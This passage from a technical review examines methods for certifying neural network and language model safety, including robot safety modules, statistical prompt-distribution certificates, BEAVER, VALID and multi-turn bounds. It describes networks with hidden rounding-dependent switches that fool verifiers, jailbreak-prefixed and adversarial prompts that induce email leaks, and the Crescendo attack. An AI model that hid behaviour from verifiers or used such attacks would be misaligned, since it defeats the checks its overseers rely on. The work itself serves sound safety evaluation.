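Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the input set needs a compact description, such as a logical constraint or a regular language (a set of texts that a machine with finitely many states can recognize). But the verifier also has to use the model's structure. A template with five blanks and 100 options for each is compact, yet it has ten billion members, and a black-box model could fail on any one of them. Interval bounds could cover 10³¹ variants of a film review because they worked from the network's weights. Another way to avoid the problem is to sample prompts and tolerate a small probability of failure.

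Agarwal and colleagues propose giving the model a usable structure by converting it into a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. Standard methods could then combine this automaton with the one that describes the input set. So far, the conversion covers only a single attention layer. It also starts by evaluating the model on every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and only two tokens for each part, this takes more than 10¹⁸ evaluations, the same kind of combinatorial explosion that the conversion was meant to avoid.

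### Verifying only the last step

If a small network makes the final decision, a verifier may not need to analyze the large model that feeds it. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents such a system for robots, called FEARL. A large controller, such as a vision-language model, reads the camera image and the instruction and outputs a context vector with entries between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 neurons combines this vector with readings from distance or position sensors and picks the robot's action.

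The requirement has the form

for every s in R and every z in [−1, 1]ⁿ, S(s, z) is not a forbidden action,

where S is the safety module, s the sensor readings, R a region of those readings and z the context vector. For example, the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. Because z ranges over all possible vectors, a proof would hold even if the controller misunderstood the instruction or hallucinated an object. The controller need not be frozen either. Corsi and colleagues trained or fine-tuned it in their experiments, and a later change to the controller alone would not invalidate a proof about the module.

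The trained modules meet the requirement only in part of this space. The verifier, ε-ProVe, samples points to find boxes of sensor readings and context vectors in which the module appears safe. It guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates the requirement, which is weaker than a proof for every input. A complete verifier could probably check such boxes exactly, since the module has only 64 neurons. Outside the certified region, a program called a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

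| Simulated task | Certified volume | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any task. Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption as low, since the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. That is fair for three of the tasks, but the vision-language-action model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. In 18 trials with a physical robot, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, and the success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Zero collisions in 18 trials are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

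Certified volume also doesn't reliably measure how often the robot is safe, because it weights every context vector equally. Corsi and colleagues instead bound how often violations occur by multiplying the violating volume by the highest density of the states that the robot visits. But if the controller's vectors lie on a thin surface inside the context space, as embeddings of real inputs often do, that density has no upper limit and the method gives no useful bound.

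The guarantee leaves everything else to the controller, including whether the robot goes to the right place. It also excludes hazards that the sensors don't measure, such as a glass the robot sets down near the edge of a table. This limits what the approach can do for a chatbot, because no measurement as simple as the robot's distance to an obstacle shows whether advice about ibuprofen is dangerous. If a requirement has to hold for every context vector, the definition of a safe answer cannot depend on what the large model understood. The approach would suit a language model that operates other software, where a small module could enforce a limit on payments whatever the user wrote, although ordinary code can do that too.

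### Ideal and deployed arithmetic

Some disputed verdicts in the verification competition come from rounding, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 at both precisions.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid switches in a small digit classifier, using sums whose computed value depends on numerical precision or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They then ran eight verifiers on networks with different switches. All eight missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. None of the eight deployment settings they tried triggered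 that hardest switch, but a different setting could.

These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks fail. They do rule out relying on a conventional proof when the network comes from an untrusted source. Rounding could also matter for an honestly trained language model, because the verified changes are so small. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can shift a number between 0.5 and 1 by almost 0.002. That shift is as large as the biggest ε in the GPT-2 output tests, and rounding can occur at every step of the calculation.

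Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation would be sound for the deployed network if it used the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network, but graphics processors often vary the order from run to run. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors within known limits, is another possibility, though NNV3 cannot yet model it.

For some small networks, the gap disappears. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights a language model writes directly from a specification, without training. Most of these networks use only small integers or short binary fractions. If the absolute values in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴ units, every partial sum is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so the order of addition does not affect the result. The researchers certified 12 of 15 networks over complete input domains, including one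 that computes a checksum for all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers. The argument fails in 16-bit arithmetic. It also does not extend to a trained language model, whose weights are rarely short fractions and whose softmax computes exponentials that no binary format can store exactly.

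## Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Language models are too large for anyone to prove that a chatbot answers every wording of the ibuprofen question safely, and some wordings probably do get a dangerous answer. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls checking a model for bias on all inputs "futile", because adversarial searches will always find a few failures. It instead uses a probability distribution over prompts as the input set and gives a statistical certificate on how often a prompt drawn from it produces a failure.

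### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer draws n prompts independently from the distribution, runs the model once on each, and counts k failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest failure rate that is still compatible with so few failures. At 95% confidence, it is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k.

If there are no failures, the left side is (1 − p)ⁿ, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 prompts this gives 0.99%, and three failures would raise it to about 2.6%. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a sample without harmful responses gives a lower bound of zero, so it can't show that harm is possible.

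The bound does not depend on the number of prompts in the distribution. Three hundred samples give the same bound for 10,000 phrasings as for all 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The developer also needs no access to the model's weights, so the method works for models of any size.

Random samples can miss a failure that an attacker finds, as with the failing corner of the two-pixel square. If one wording in 10,000 gets dangerous advice, 300 random prompts miss it 97% of the time, and whoever discovers it can use it every time. Even without an attacker, a 1% bound allows 10,000 failures a day for a chatbot that receives a million requests daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure.

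Choosing the best of several candidates on the same sample weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a safety filter's instructions on 300 attacks and keeps one that missed none, which may have been luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. Dividing 5% by 20 doubles the bound on the miss rate, for no misses in 300, from about 1% to about 2%.

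### Programs that generate prompts

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduce a small programming language for defining distributions of prompts. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. For a medical question, it can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a random drug from a medical knowledge graph with over 100,000 nodes.
2. Pick a disease that the drug treats.
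3. Pick another disease that makes the drug dangerous to take.
4. Insert both diseases into a template that asks for a drug matching this description.
5. Send the question to the model and compare its answer with the drug from step 1.

Lumos repeats this n times and computes the Clopper–Pearson bounds. The programmer can make some nodes more likely than others. The bounds require independent runs, so every run has to start from the same state. A judge that retains earlier answers, or software that stores and reuses them, would break this independence.

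The language generalizes three earlier certificates. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) sampled questions from a knowledge graph and found that larger models understood more. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in an attribute such as gender. Both prompts start with the same random prefix, for example a mixture of known jailbreaks (instructions written to get past safety training). The model fails on a pair if a classifier finds bias in the difference between its responses.

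The third certificate concerns conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, link harmful questions with similar meanings and generate each conversation as a random walk along the links. In an adaptive version, the walk moves toward the most harmful request while the model complies and away from it after a refusal. For the worst model, Wang and colleagues certified that the probability of catastrophic responses is at least 70% on some of these distributions of conversations.

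Lumos also adds specifications for vision-language models in driving. A program picks the weather and the objects in a scene, and a simulator renders the image. In one specification, the model must say whether a right turn is possible, and the road is always clear. In another, it must say whether the car has to stop, and the scene may or may not contain a barrier. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers.

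| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Stopping | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Stopping | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's failure rate of at least 90% in rain a critical safety risk. But in the example they print, the model advises against the turn because of poor visibility, which is too cautious at worst. Llava made a more dangerous mistake when it answered that the road was clear in front of a barrier. The scores don't show how often such mistakes happen, because they combine missed barriers with needless stops. A model that always answered "no" would be right in every scene without a barrier, and the programmer decides how many such scenes there are.

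### Bounding all the answers to one prompt

For chatbots that pick tokens at random, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer to a single prompt. Like the tool of Gross and colleagues, its verifier builds a tree of possible continuations, but it always extends the most probable unfinished answer and treats unexplored continuations as undecided.

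In a small example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and a rule forbids commands that delete files or change their permissions. The first run of the model gives a probability of 0.60 for an answer that starts with "ls", 0.15 for "echo" and 0.12 for "rm", which deletes files. After eight runs, BEAVER has found three acceptable answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and a forbidden one with 0.09. Without sampling, this establishes that the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 0.58 and at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the answers that BEAVER has not resolved.

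BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if its upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is below 0.9, which means a forbidden answer has a probability above 10%. In the example, the bound is 0.91, slightly too high to certify the prompt as risky. If BEAVER rejected forbidden commands as soon as their first word appeared, the bound would fall to 0.83 and the prompt would count as risky.

To extend this to a distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task, ran BEAVER on each, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. The privacy task uses addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Each prompt lists five people with their addresses, then names a sixth person, and an adversarial system prompt urges the model to comply. An answer is forbidden if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.

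With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show which model leaks least. The lower bound was at least 27% for every model on a task about insecure code, and it ranged from 14% to 90% across models on toxic language.

The 42% in the privacy result is a share of prompts, not the rate at which models leak an address. If 42% of prompts have a leak probability above 10%, the average leak probability is only guaranteed to exceed 4.2%, although it may be much higher. The result also gives little information about which prompts are safe. On the code task, BEAVER certified 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe for the smallest model, and left 143 undecided.

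Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a method based on sampling. That baseline adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers sampled, so it needs a large share of all possible answers to reach a verdict. Ordinary sampling would do much better if a small chance of error is acceptable. The baseline's limit of 2,500 model runs allows at least 78 answers of up to 32 tokens. If 55 of the 78 were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the toxicity rate would be well above 50%, and a prompt needs only 10% to count as risky.

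The bounds apply to the model's raw probabilities, whereas many chatbots sample in ways that make unlikely tokens even rarer. Chaudhary and colleagues combined BEAVER with Lumos and found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 leaks private email addresses with a probability of at least 24%. That figure is the average of ten bounds, each of which individually has 95% confidence. When they instead sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for the leak rate was 1% to 6%. Ordinary users would see a rate closer to that range, but anyone who downloads the weights can change the settings.

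BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. The number of possible answers grows quickly with their length. The privacy answers have at most 16 tokens, while a reply to the ibuprofen question could easily have 200.

### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do without a distribution of prompts. They want a medical chatbot to stay on the subject of medicine whatever the user types. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model G, trained from scratch on medical text. The main model L proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if

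L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k controls how strict the test is. If the system rejects T proposals in a row, it declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can raise this bound. For example, an off-topic answer might have ten tokens, each with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) under the guide. With k = 5 and T = 1, the system releases that answer with a probability of at most 2⁵⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵.

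The bound covers one exact answer, but many answers are off-topic. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers of ten tokens gives 2⁵⁰ times the probability that the guide itself writes one of them, so the total is useful only if the guide does so less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute such a total, and instead report the largest bound over a list of off-topic answers.

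This makes one of their examples too optimistic. They consider a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate giving one answer from the list per year, and they recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is right for a single answer, but if the list has 1,000 answers, each with that bound, the guarantee allows the service to give about 300 listed answers a year.

Stricter bounds also block more good answers. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every listed answer, the system rejected 15% of genuine medical answers, and its score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

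Staying on topic is also much easier to define than giving safe advice. "Yes, that's fine" and "No, don't take it" are both plausible medical answers to the ibuprofen question, and the guide can't identify the right one because the question isn't part of its input. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings. It therefore protects a medical chatbot against helping with tax fraud, but not against giving bad medical advice.

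### Conversations

A bound for one reply weakens quickly over a conversation. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before it, then 20 replies are all safe with a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This calculation depends on the 99% holding after any earlier messages, which tests on single prompts don't establish. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though each message passes a filter on its own.

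Sampling whole conversations avoids the multiplication. If 300 independent conversations of 20 turns contain no failure, the failure rate per conversation is below 1% at 95% confidence, regardless of how the turns affect each other. Wang and colleagues take this approach with their random walks. But it requires specifying how the user reacts to each answer, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) identifies as the requirement for extending its method to conversations.

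Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, seek a safety bound that holds against an attacker who adapts to every reply. They represent each conversation so far as an embedding and group the embeddings into clusters called modes. Replies may be safer while a conversation stays in one mode than when it moves to another. In their example, 17 turns stay within a mode and are each 98% safe, while three move between modes and are each 70% safe. The bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.24. They compare this with 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, the bound for a worst case of 90% at every turn.

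The two numbers can't describe the same chatbot, because if some moves are only 70% safe, the worst case over all turns can't be 90%. A consistent comparison would use 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which makes the improvement look far larger. But the improvement depends on limiting the attacker to three moves, because an attacker who can change mode at every turn returns the bound to 0.0008.

A further assumption, safety persistence, is that with probability at least β, each turn keeps the conversation safe and preserves a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The bound for k turns is then βᵏ. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe, but β can't be greater than p because persistence requires staying safe. Their experiments with Llama 2 used 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, so at least one of these estimates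 must be wrong.

The combined method certified a probability of at least 55% that GPT-4o stays safe for five turns, compared with 44% from simple multiplication. For Llama 2 over 20 turns, the bound was only 2%. Both results depend on estimates from 100 samples per mode, which can't establish the worst case over every state in the mode. Even for a fixed distribution, 100 samples without a failure would give a lower bound of only 97% per turn, or 55% over 20 turns.

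These certificates cover attackers who change at most five characters in each reference message. Liu and colleagues also tested Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads a conversation from harmless questions to harmful ones. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn Crescendo conversations, above the certified 55%. The researchers state that the formal guarantee doesn't cover Crescendo, so this result doesn't test whether the bound is correct.

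### Who chooses the distribution

The 42% figure for leaked addresses depends on the jailbreak instructions that Wadhwa and colleagues chose. If such contexts made up 1% of the prompts a model receives, and the other prompts never caused leaks, the risky share would be about 0.42%. Both figures would be correct for their own distributions. The privacy prompts also combine each of only 50 requests with 100 to 200 contexts, so the interval covers at most 10,000 prompts and doesn't extend to requests about other people.

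A developer or a critic can therefore get the result they want by choosing easier or harder prompts. Using filtered paraphrases from a language model also biases the result, though less deliberately, because they differ from what users type.

A small mismatch between tested and real prompts can be harmless. If no prompt is more than ten times as common among users as in the certified distribution, a certified failure rate of 1% limits the failure rate among users to 10%. But the certified rate does not limit failures on prompts that users write and the distribution never produces.

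*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study let a model answer only when its stated confidence was above a threshold. It set thresholds on ARC, a collection of school science questions, aiming to keep errors to 20% of the answers given. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded that limit by 30 percentage points, so about half of its answers were wrong. Qwen 2.5 14B exceeded it by only one point. The ARC results alone could not guarantee which of these outcomes to expect.

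The certificate also depends on whoever, or whatever, decides that an answer is a failure. The judges in the Lumos specifications include a search for typical refusal phrases, a small classifier and GPT-4o. If R is the true failure rate, the judge reports failures at a rate of

t R + f (1 − R),

where t is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses these two rates to correct the certificate. If the judge catches half of all failures, 300 answers without a single flag only show that the failure rate is below 2%, instead of 1%. Finding t requires examples with reliable labels, and t may be lower for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

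A rule may measure the wrong thing even if a program applies it perfectly. In the Enron task, the five example addresses share the target's domain, so they may show how the company forms addresses from names. A model could then guess the sixth address without having memorized it, and the guess would count as a leak. Wadhwa and colleagues respond to doubts about such rules by arguing that if the rules are unreliable, "all benchmarking is unreliable". That is a fair defence against someone who prefers ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't make the certificate more accurate.

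Chaudhary and colleagues have a better reply to the objection about distributions. Every test uses some distribution, and a Lumos program at least states it in a form that others can read, change and run again. They report that Lumos programs are half as long as equivalent Python programs. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all their specifications after up to three revisions of the descriptions it received. Even when the program is short, the whole distribution can still be hard to inspect, because much of its content is in graphs with thousands of nodes and in external tools such as the simulator.

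Separate results for each condition also let readers apply their own weights. Someone who expects heavy rain on one journey in ten can combine Qwen2-VL's two intervals for right turns into an overall accuracy of 71% to 80%, with at least 90% confidence. If they expect it on four journeys in ten, the range is 48% to 57%. Reweighting can't account for fog, because the program never generated any.
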